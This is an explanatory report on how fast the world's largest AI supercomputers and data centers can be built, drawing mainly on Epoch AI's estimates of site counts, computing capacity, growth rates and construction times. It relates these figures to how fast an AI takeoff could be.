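# How quickly very large AI supercomputers can be built, and what that means for a fast AI takeoff

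## What is a world-class AI supercomputer, and why does its supply matter?

An AI supercomputer is a large number of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Companies use these machines to make and run systems such as ChatGPT, and the largest fill whole campuses. How quickly more can be built depends mostly on factories, building sites and power lines. That speed also matters for AI safety researchers, who have long asked how abruptly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

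One of the largest AI supercomputers is in Abilene, Texas. The cloud computing company Oracle owns its chips, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that on November 1, 2026 the site had 824 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity for its computing hardware and as much computing capacity as 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The site actually uses newer Nvidia chips, the B200 and B300. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 B300s, enough for six of the eight buildings. If the other two each hold the same number of B200s, Abilene has about 400,000 chips. The campus covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers), and Epoch AI's measurements show that the computer halls take up only about a tenth of it.

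Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of this supercomputer's eight buildings, with 618 MW, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI counts those two, a quarter of the machine, as running from November. It inferred that date from overhead images, in which Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked seven months before its estimated opening.

### Units and definitions

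Chips of different makes and years do different amounts of work, so a plain chip count is misleading. The H100-equivalent (H100e) instead expresses any collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations that all the chips could do in a second by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. Abilene's peak is 2.02 × 10^21, or about 1.02 million H100e. Each B300 counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

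A machine's peak computing power is a decent guide to how useful it is for training a model, but a worse guide to how useful it is for running one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China. The H20 has a seventh of the H100's peak computing power, yet it runs some trained models about as well because it can move data in and out of memory quickly.

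IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads. To estimate the capacity the whole site needs, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. At Abilene, each building has 103 MW of IT power and needs about 147 MW in total. Actual consumption averages perhaps 60 to 80% of these capacities.

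All such figures are rough. Epoch AI often infers IT power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it estimates that four in five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cost is even less certain. Without access to Oracle's invoices, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt ($26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works), so any error in the power estimate produces a proportional error in the cost.

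An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings that house AI chips, and it may hold one AI supercomputer or several. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 km of each other, whether or not a network connects them. To count supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues considered limiting each one to a single building, a campus, or a fixed distance such as two or five miles. They also considered setting no limit on location, so that any set of chips able to train a large model would qualify. They chose the campus, largely because public reports almost never describe the network.

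A data center is not always a single supercomputer. Colossus 2, in and around Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Epoch AI lists it as one data center. The Russian outlet ServerNews, in *Spam и Gun Range*, reports that Musk is adding two sites to it in neighboring Mississippi, one intended for making models and the other for running them. It would be odd to call the result one supercomputer, even though it is a single entry in a ranking.

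### Two meanings of "world-class"

"World-class" can mean a fixed size, such as 100,000 H100e or more, or a size relative to the current record, such as at least half the capacity of the largest existing machine. The choice matters a great deal because the record rises so fast.

SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, still meets the fixed standard for world-class but no longer meets the relative one, even though it has grown. In September 2024 it was the largest known site in the world, with 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. Its owner kept enlarging it, and by June 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* put it at 276,000 H100e. That is less than a fifth of the 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2, which held the record in November 2026.

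Which AI data center is the largest depends on the week and on whether you measure power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first on November 6, with 1,037 MW of IT power. A later edition ranked Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 MW. In that edition, New Carlisle was second by power but third by computing capacity, behind Abilene, because its chips do less computation per watt.

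Researchers have used both relative and fixed thresholds. Pilz and colleagues include any system with at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. That threshold was about 2,000 H100e in March 2025 and would be nearly 15,000 today, measured against Colossus 2. Epoch AI's data center list uses a fixed threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, and a lower one outside the United States. With chips like those at Abilene, 100 MW supports about 124,000 H100e.

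For questions about takeoff, it is usually better to define a world-class supercomputer by a fixed size, because a given AI system needs a certain amount of hardware whatever the current record is. A definition relative to the record is more useful for asking how many companies can compete at the front. While the record is rising steeply, only a few machines can be near it, however many are built, so a claim that the world has "only a few" world-class machines may just reflect the relative definition.

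### Training and inference

Training is the process of making a model, which starts as a vast set of adjustable numbers. The chips run the model on examples or tasks, change the numbers slightly to improve the result, and repeat this many times. In a large run, each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips must keep combining their results before they can continue, so one slow connection can leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

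The chips in an AI supercomputer are packed tightly to keep the delay between them short. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. For the same reason, Oracle designed the network it uses at Abilene for sites that fit within a two-kilometer radius. A site with a poor network can still be converted for training fairly cheaply, since Pilz and colleagues estimate that replacing the network costs 10 to 20% as much as the whole system.

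A training run doesn't have to stay on one campus either. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses, describes this as a growing focus for the industry. Splitting a run lets a company use spare electricity wherever it finds it, but makes the run more complicated and adds points at which it can fail. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that training on a single site would remain the norm for two more years, though it considered this far from certain.

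Inference means running a finished model. The chips that serve one copy still need fast links between them, but separate copies can answer separate requests without exchanging anything, so an operator can put one copy in Texas and another in Malaysia. Distance from the user hardly matters either. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

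Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that this mixture made it inefficient for training SpaceXAI's own model, Grok. Musk rented the site to Anthropic, a rival developer, for inference. Chips that are poorly suited to training the next model can thus still work well for running thousands of copies of the last one. Much more hardware could run copies of a powerful AI than could have trained it.

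### Stock, output and lead time

Suppose a city has 300 buses, which are its installed stock. Its supplier's factory builds 60 a year, which is the output, and a bus ordered today arrives in eighteen months, which is the lead time. If the mayor wants a fleet of 3,000 within two years, the factory would have to build 1,350 a year. Offering more money may move the city up the queue, but the factory will still build only 60 a year until somebody enlarges it, and the enlargement has its own lead time.

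For AI, installed stock means all the AI computing capacity in existence at a given date, and output means the capacity manufactured in a given period, usually a year. Lead time is the wait between ordering or starting something and having it in use. Unlike the bus factory's output, chip output has been growing, and each generation of chips does more than the last. The distinction between stock and output still holds, though, and people who talk about "getting more compute" often blur it. One company can quickly multiply its share of the stock by renting or buying from others, but the world can add only what its factories make. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of Colossus 1's capacity, Anthropic had more hardware, but the world's installed stock did not change.

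### The takeoff question

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and a fast takeoff is one that takes months or a few years. Suppose the first AI able to do the work of a good human researcher needs one of the few largest machines in the world just to run. (The essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues against this view.) There would then be only one such AI, or a few, and a plan that required a great many of them would have to wait for more hardware. If it takes many years to get ten or a thousand times as much hardware, a takeoff that depends on more machines cannot be fast. The wait may be short if other data centers already have enough hardware when the software arrives, which is called a hardware overhang.

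Ten Abilenes would have about 8 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and cost about $310 billion. That much hardware already exists under many owners, since the sites in Epoch AI's ranking have 15.7 GW between them. A thousand Abilenes would have 824 GW and cost about $31 trillion, while Epoch AI puts the electricity supply of the entire United States at around 500 GW. Nobody could reach the equivalent of a thousand Abilenes just by building more copies of today's machine, so better chips or better software would have to supply a large part of the increase.

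Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much of the research on takeoff, models the effective computing power behind the largest training run as the product of software quality, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. Doubling software quality raises effective computing power as much as doubling the hardware, and it requires no construction. A limit on new machines therefore slows takeoff only to the extent that better software can't make up for it.

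AI supercomputers have a long production chain. It begins in a fab, a factory that makes the calculating parts of chips on silicon discs called logic wafers. The fab prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the calculating part and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the calculating parts and memory on one base. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, calls its version CoWoS. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards with ordinary processors, network links and metal plates for liquid coolant, then stack the boards in racks. Meanwhile, builders clear the land and put up the halls, along with the chillers or cooling towers that carry the heat away. Finally, the site needs electricity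 from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both.

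## How many have been built in the past two years?

In September 2024 only one known site, Colossus 1, had reached 100,000 H100e. By November 2026 about 25 more had, and the true number is probably higher because nobody has a complete list. Only five sites have at least half the capacity of the largest.

### Counting the sites

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list, and its June 11, 2026 edition gives dated estimates for 56 sites. A simple count includes each site whose latest estimate dated June 11 or earlier is at least 100,000 H100e. It excludes figures with later dates, which are plans, and a leftover row labeled "TEST", which duplicates Google's site in Omaha.

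By that rule, there was one site in September 2024, 11 at the end of 2025, and 25 on June 11, 2026. Ten of the 25 first qualified in mid-April 2026 or later.

The count is very different under the other standard from the previous section, at least half the current record. Three sites met it at the end of September 2024: Colossus 1 and Google's Papillion and New Albany sites. Five met it in June 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta fell just short, with 370,000 H100e against a threshold of 380,000, but three days later Epoch AI put it at twice that size.

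Updating the count to November takes a few corrections. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, a copy of Epoch AI's data from September 4, lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China at 32,000 H100e, down from 130,000 in the June edition, so it no longer counts. The Lake Mariner site was on the June list with 110,000, but Epoch AI's change log shows it at 59,000 until October 31, when it rose to 293,000, so it still counts. Two Meta sites, Aiken and Los Lunas, had also passed the threshold by early November, with 147,000 and 134,000. If the other June estimates still hold, the total is 26.

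| | End of September 2024 | June 11, 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with 100,000 H100e or more | 1 | 25 | 26 or more |
| Sites with at least half the record | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The count could be well above 26. Epoch AI's list has grown to 99 sites since June, and some of the additions are surely large. Using the latest figure for each, the 26 sites together have about 9.4 million H100e, while Globaia's copy of the list gives a total of about 13.9 million for all sites in September. Part of the difference is growth at the 26 sites since their June estimates, but the rest must be at other sites. Another five sites were due to reach the threshold between mid-June and the end of August 2026, and if all of them opened on time, the count is already 31.

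Openings do slip, though, so it's safer to leave plans out. The June edition projected that Amazon's New Carlisle site would reach 820,000 H100e on June 21, but it got there on October 19. Meta's Prometheus was due to have a million by October 1, but Epoch AI put it at 770,000 at the end of November. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to open on November 15 with 990,000, which would have made it the third largest in the world, but it is not among the top five.

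### How fast the record has grown

The record for the largest AI supercomputer has often passed from one site to another, and several times a site has regained it by adding buildings. Each row below is a new record.

| Date | Site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
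| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the record from August 2024 to June 2026. The fit gives growth of 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. This rate is uncertain because there are few data points and each is an estimate. When Epoch AI randomly shifted the sizes and dates and refitted the line 1,000 times, the middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

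The months since then fit the same trend. The increase from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e took about 27 months, which is 3.9 doublings of about seven months each. In June, Epoch AI predicted that until the second half of 2027 no site would meaningfully exceed the 1.1 million H100e expected at Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 itself grew by a third in November.

Electrical capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the record sites has grown 3.3x a year, so they have been getting roughly 1.4x as much computation out of each watt every year (3.3 / 2.3). The rest of the growth came from sites that can draw more electricity.

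The study by Pilz and colleagues covers a longer period and finds slower growth. They collected public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, which they think held 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* quotes the breakdown as 1.6x more chips a year and 1.6x more performance from each chip. Power needs doubled every year, faster than the number of chips, so power per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, grew about 1.25x a year.

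The study shows that systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 several companies had systems with more than 100,000. Over the same period, the share of computing power in the data set owned by companies rather than governments or universities rose from about 40% to 80%.

Growth may have sped up from 2.5x to 3.3x a year, but the evidence is thin. The newer figure covers less than two years, and its range includes 2.5x. The two data sets also measure slightly different things, since one counts supercomputers and the other counts data centers.

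### How reliable the counts are

Most of these companies don't publish the size of their sites, so Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images and local permits. In the images, it identifies an AI data center by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute, so a company normally needs an air quality permit for them, and the application lists their number and size.

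Cooling equipment is a good guide to IT power because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI describes one building at Google's Omaha site with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives these towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies almost exactly the same capacity. Dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment gives the IT power.

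This method isn't always reliable. Epoch AI at first mistook the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for another type and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no fans visible from above.

Estimates of computing capacity can be further off than estimates of power, because they also depend on which chips a site uses. Unless the owner has said, Epoch AI assumes the kind that the owner was buying about three months earlier. The revised entry for Zhangbei has 213,000 of Nvidia's weak H20s and 169 MW of IT power. If the same 169 MW ran chips like those at Abilene, the site would have about 209,000 H100e, more than six times as much as with the H20s.

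For the record holders, Epoch AI expects its figure for computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and the opening date to be within three months. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. With errors that large, six of the 25 sites in June could be below the 100,000 H100e line because they were estimated at less than 150,000, and five others estimated at between 67,000 and 100,000 could be above it. These errors should partly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than any single entry.

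Sites missing from the list are a bigger problem. When Epoch AI launched the list in late 2025, it had 13 sites, all in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that they held about 15% of the world's computing capacity. The list's share was 26% at the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI estimated it at 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Much of that rise comes from adding sites that already existed to the list. Epoch AI's June edition listed 5.2 million H100e running at the end of March. Globaia's copy from September gives about 9.1 million for the same date, though this figure is rough because the copy fills in the months between estimates. Anyone who compares the size of the list in two editions will therefore overestimate how fast companies are building. The count in the table mostly avoids this problem up to June 2026 because its first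 two columns come from the same edition.

The count of sites near the record is probably much closer to complete. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, and it's hard to hide a campus that draws as much power as a city. Any sites this large that it missed are most likely outside the United States, where its search has been less thorough.

### The world's installed stock

Half of the machines have not been located, so the best way to estimate the installed stock is to count the chips sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue between chip models and divides each share by that model's estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. For the chips Google designs for itself, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

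Nvidia's shipment figures are the one good check on this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty about individual sites.

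Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about 13.5 million of those were new.

Two rough calculations bring the figure up to date. The first uses the list of sites, which covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. At the list's September average of about 1.05 million H100e per gigawatt, those sites support 16.5 million H100e. If that is 46% of the world's capacity, the world has about 36 million. The ends of the coverage interval give a range of 21 to 55 million, but the low end can't be right, since it would mean that almost nothing had been added in 2026.

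The second calculation uses sales. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Extending the 2025 figures at that rate gives about 42 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026. Chips take about three months to go from sale to use, so somewhat fewer would have been running in early December. The two estimates are close and suggest an installed stock of roughly 40 million H100e.

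### Why there are so few giants

The largest AI supercomputer, Colossus 2, has 1.475 million H100e. The world's stock of AI chips, 36 to 42 million H100e, would be enough for 24 to 28 machines of that size, but only one exists. The second largest, Abilene, is about 30% smaller. The five largest sites together have about 4.9 million H100e, or an eighth of the stock.

One reason is that the chips belong to different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If the five had equal shares, each would have enough for three or four machines the size of Colossus 2. The remaining 29% belongs to many smaller owners, most of whom have too few chips for one machine that size.

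Each company also spreads its chips over many places. Google owned seven of the 25 sites in the June count, which together had about 1.28 million H100e. That was well above the record at the time, but the largest site, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had only 310,000. Spreading chips out makes sense because a campus can only take as many as its power supply and cooling allow, and it's often easier to find 150 MW in each of seven towns than a gigawatt in one. Chips used for inference also don't need to be together.

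The age of the chips also matters. Companies bought about a third of the end-2025 stock before 2025, when the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100e, and installed those chips in the buildings that existed at the time. Moving them to a new hall now would mean shutting down working machines, and a company with the power for a new hall would much rather fill it with new chips.

The ceiling of about 25 has not risen either. In March 2026 it was 29 (a stock of 20.2 million divided by that month's record of 690,000). Both the stock and the record have grown a lot since then, which is why the number of sites near the record has hardly changed while the number above a fixed threshold has risen sharply.

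### How fast the stock can grow

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's January estimate that global AI compute capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. At that rate, it would grow about 11x in two years.

That assumes output keeps growing too. Suppose instead that chipmakers keep producing at today's rate. Call today's stock 1. If it is growing smoothly by a factor of g a year, it will be g^t after t years, and its current rate of increase is ln g, the natural logarithm of g. For g = 3.3 this is 1.19. If few chips are wearing out, the rate of increase equals output, so the industry is making 1.19 times today's stock every year. Two years of constant output would add 2 × 1.19, and the stock would reach 1 + 2 ln 3.3, or about 3.4 times today's.

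The bus factory in the previous section built only a fifth of the city's fleet each year. AI chip output is much larger relative to the existing stock, so the stock would grow to 3.4x its size in two years even without new factories. Reaching 11x depends entirely on chipmakers producing more each year than the year before.

The 3.3x figure may already be too high. It includes 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as demand took off and quarterly additions were growing about 6x a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown 2.5x a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

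| | 3.3x a year | 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7 months | 9 months |
| Stock after two years if growth continues | 10.9x | 6.3x |
| Stock after two years if output stays constant | 3.4x | 2.8x |
| Time to reach 10x | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Time to reach 1,000x | 5.8 years | 7.5 years |

Part of this growth comes from better chips, so capacity can grow tenfold without ten times as many data centers. A thousandfold increase still takes about ten doublings, or nearly six years at the faster rate and seven and a half at the slower one.

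## How long does one site take from bare land to working machine?

New AI chips can't run until they have a building, power and cooling. Across five of the largest US sites, the median time from land clearing to the first working building was 16 months. Only three sites on Epoch AI's list have reached a gigawatt of total power. Colossus 2 took about 16 months to get there, and the other two took more than two years.

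### The stages of construction

Most of the work on a single building has to happen in order. Crews prepare the ground, pour the foundation, raise the frame, close the roof and finish the interior, then bring in the racks of chips, connect them and test them. Meanwhile, the company can order its chips, another contractor can build the substation or gas plant, and crews can put cooling equipment outside the walls before the roof is finished. The opening date depends on whichever of these finishes last.

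Before construction starts, the developer needs land, permits and a source of electricity. That stage is hard to time from outside, so Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. At Abilene, this leaves out a 200 MW substation dating from 2022, two years before the count starts.

The measured build time can change a lot with the choice of starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at Amazon's New Carlisle site started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that land clearing started in February 2024 and that the same seven buildings were running in June 2025, 16 months later.

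The shell is heavy but fairly ordinary construction. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin used 46.6 miles (75 km) of deep foundation piles and 26.5 million pounds (12,000 tonnes) of structural steel. Much of the fit-out is plumbing and wiring. Fairwater has 120 miles of underground power cable and 72.6 miles of piping.

A company can shorten the shell stage, but that only helps if everything else is ready. At its Prometheus site in Ohio, Meta houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* says these take months to put up instead of the traditional four years. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, 18 tents were standing at the end of August 2026, but only four were working. Infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of those four, while the rest were still waiting for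 on-site gas power.

Racks can arrive before a building is finished. Epoch AI notes that Oracle began delivering them to Abilene's first building in June 2025, although interior work was due to continue until September. The building was fully operational around September 26. It holds about 50,000 chips, or roughly 700 racks of 72, so Oracle must have installed nearly eight racks a day.

Technicians then connect the racks with fiber-optic cable, and engineers test the power, cooling and chips under load. They can test each rack as it arrives, but they can't test the whole machine until the network is complete. These last steps are slow, even when the equipment outside looks ready. Abilene's third building appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment by mid-January 2026, but Epoch AI estimates a late May opening.

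### From roof to operation

Satellite images rarely show what is happening inside a building, so Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. This allows time for interior fit-out, rack installation and network integration. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place after 150 days, Epoch postpones the date until there is evidence of both.

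For the largest sites, 150 days looks optimistic. One building at New Carlisle had its roof by May 10, 2025 and was operational by December 23, a gap of 227 days. Another there took 178 days. Abilene's fourth building had a roof by late September 2025 and probably opened in late May 2026, about 240 days later. These opening dates are estimates, but they suggest six to eight months from roof to operation is more typical.

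Epoch AI itself sometimes allows more than its usual five months. For the two newest buildings at New Carlisle, it added four months because the cooling units next to them were unfinished.

### How Colossus 1 opened in four months

SpaceXAI built its first Memphis site much faster. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the company filled a closed Electrolux appliance factory with 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days. Epoch AI's dates roughly agree. SpaceXAI added a road to the site on April 24, 2024, and had 25,000 H100e running after 109 days and 100,000 after 131 days.

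SpaceXAI started with an existing factory, although *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes this as building "from scratch". The company could therefore skip the foundations, frame and roof, which take up most of the first year at a site like Abilene.

Temporary equipment saved more time by postponing some of the construction until after the site opened. Cleanview, which tracks data center power projects, reports that the site powered up four months after the first mobile generators arrived. By May 2025 it was drawing 150 MW from the public grid. SpaceXAI first used air-cooled chillers and later replaced them with large cooling towers. During the changeover in autumn 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, and the last chillers were not out of use until February 2026.

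Even at Colossus 1, the pace did not last. The next 100,000 H100e took another 168 days, longer than the first 100,000.

### Colossus 2, Abilene and Hyperion

Times in the table start from Epoch AI's date for land clearing at each site. A site reaches 1 GW of total power when its IT power is roughly 700 to 830 MW.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW of total power | IT power after two years |
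|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 16 months | 1,246 MW (after 21 months) |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months | 626 MW |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months | 412 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months | Not yet | 0 |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | 36 months (projected) | 36 months (projected) | 0 |

Colossus 2 also started with an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, by September 8, 2025 it had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but its gas turbines were not fully connected. The turbines were just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because SpaceXAI expected faster approval there. The first chips were running by mid-October. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that the site reached 200 MW in six months, which fits the chiller date better than the date the first chips were running. Capacity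 then doubled by April 2026 and again by June.

Abilene was built on bare land, so it is a better guide to how quickly an ordinary new site can be built. Its first building opened in September 2025, the second in December, two more in May 2026 and another two by September. If the last two opened on November 1, as Epoch AI estimates, the whole campus took 29 months. Building in stages let OpenAI use the first chips for more than a year while construction continued.

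Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is taking much longer to open. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* shows foundations under way in October 2025 and finished roofs on two buildings by April 2026. The 150-day rule would put their opening in September 2026. New power stations able to supply 1.8 GW were due in December, but Epoch AI, relying on a Meta blog post, doesn't expect the first phase to open until January 2028. It assigns all 1,632 MW of IT power to that date, so the real opening may well be more gradual.

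Hyperion's final size is even less certain than its opening date. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* announces an expansion to 5 GW of IT capacity. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that all of that capacity will be built at this one site.

### How the forecasts turned out

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI published forecasts for several of these sites. Most were for 1 GW of total power, so comparing them with later estimates of IT power requires multiplying those estimates by the usual overhead allowance of 1.2 or 1.4. At 147 MW per building, Abilene passes 1 GW with its seventh building.

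| Site and milestone | Forecast | Latest estimate | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus, 1 GW | May 2026 | January to July 2027 (projected) | 8 to 14 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month |
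| Fairwater Wisconsin, full site | September 2027 | May 2028 (projected) | 8 months |

Every milestone came later than Epoch AI forecast, or is now expected to. Most were only a few months away when it made the forecasts, so the delays are large relative to the waits it forecast. The remaining wait was about twice as long as forecast at New Carlisle and about 1.4 times as long at Abilene.

The immediate causes differed by site. At New Carlisle, five buildings still had unfinished backup generators in February 2026. Colossus 2 was short of cooling in January, when its first large cooling array was nearly complete and two more were under construction. Both explanations are inferences from satellite images, not statements by the owners.

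Epoch AI's history of Abilene does not explain the delay, though one building still had no chillers in March. The Information reported that electrical equipment was so hard to get that an OpenAI manager said they had almost considered assembling their own transformers.

Prometheus slipped the most because of its gas plants. Cleanview says two 200 MW plants were due in the third quarter of 2026, but Epoch AI now expects full operation at the end of November. Six more tents depend on another plant and may stand idle until the middle of 2028. The range in the table reflects uncertainty about overheads. Prometheus reaches 1 GW in January 2027 with an allowance of 1.4, and in July with 1.2.

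Epoch AI also overestimated how much of Prometheus was already running. In June 2026 it put the site at 760,000 H100e, but its October edition gives 419,000 for the same period. On the revised figures, Prometheus never held the world record, so its two entries don't belong in the previous section's table of records. The growth trend barely changes, because other sites set the first and last records.

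The timing of the first phase at Fairwater Wisconsin was close to the forecast. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that the site was going live ahead of the company's schedule, and Oladimeji (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed full operation on June 23. The later phases were delayed because the plan changed. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in January 2025, and by May 2026 crews were regrading part of the land for a new design with nine more buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

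Microsoft's Fayetteville site near Atlanta was also forecast to reach roughly 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI now estimates its IT power at 636 MW, which is less than 1 GW in total even with the larger allowance for overheads.

The forecasts were much better than some company claims. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power that week. Epoch AI had correctly predicted that Colossus 2 would have about 1.4 million H100e in 2026.

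Delays are common at other data centers too, although researchers disagree about how common. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of the 110 projects planned for 2025 were late and expected delays at 30 to 50% of projects in 2026, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that keeps its own data center database, objects that most of those 2026 projects had not started construction and were never likely to open that year.

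*Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a report by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, finds that build times for projects that break ground have fallen by five months. A site with roofs and cooling equipment should therefore count for far more than an announcement when estimating what will open in the next two years.

### The range from start to 1 GW

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power at 1 to 3.6 years. The low end was SpaceXAI's projection for Colossus 2, which actually took about 1.3 years. New Carlisle took 2.1 years and Abilene 2.4.

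The headline of Epoch AI (2025), that gigawatt-scale build times "can be 2 years or less", is still true, but so far only Colossus 2 has been built that quickly.

The high end has also moved up. Land clearing for the first buildings at Prometheus began in April 2022, so the site will probably take about five years to reach 1 GW. Hyperion, at a projected three years, is a better example of a slow build for a dedicated AI site, because Meta added many of the Prometheus buildings much later than the first ones.

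Government supercomputers have often taken much longer to procure. In 2015 the US Department of Energy ordered Aurora, a scientific supercomputer for Argonne National Laboratory, for delivery in 2018. Intel then canceled the processor it was designed around, and the department switched to a much more powerful machine. Researchers got full access in January 2025, almost ten years after the original order. Much of the delay came from planning around chips that did not exist yet, whereas most AI companies buy systems that Nvidia already makes in bulk.

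### Why many sites can go up at once

A long lead time delays each site, but it doesn't limit how many can open in a year. If 60 sites are under construction and each takes two years, about 30 will open every year. If developers start twice as many sites, twice as many will open two years later, provided there are enough workers and equipment.

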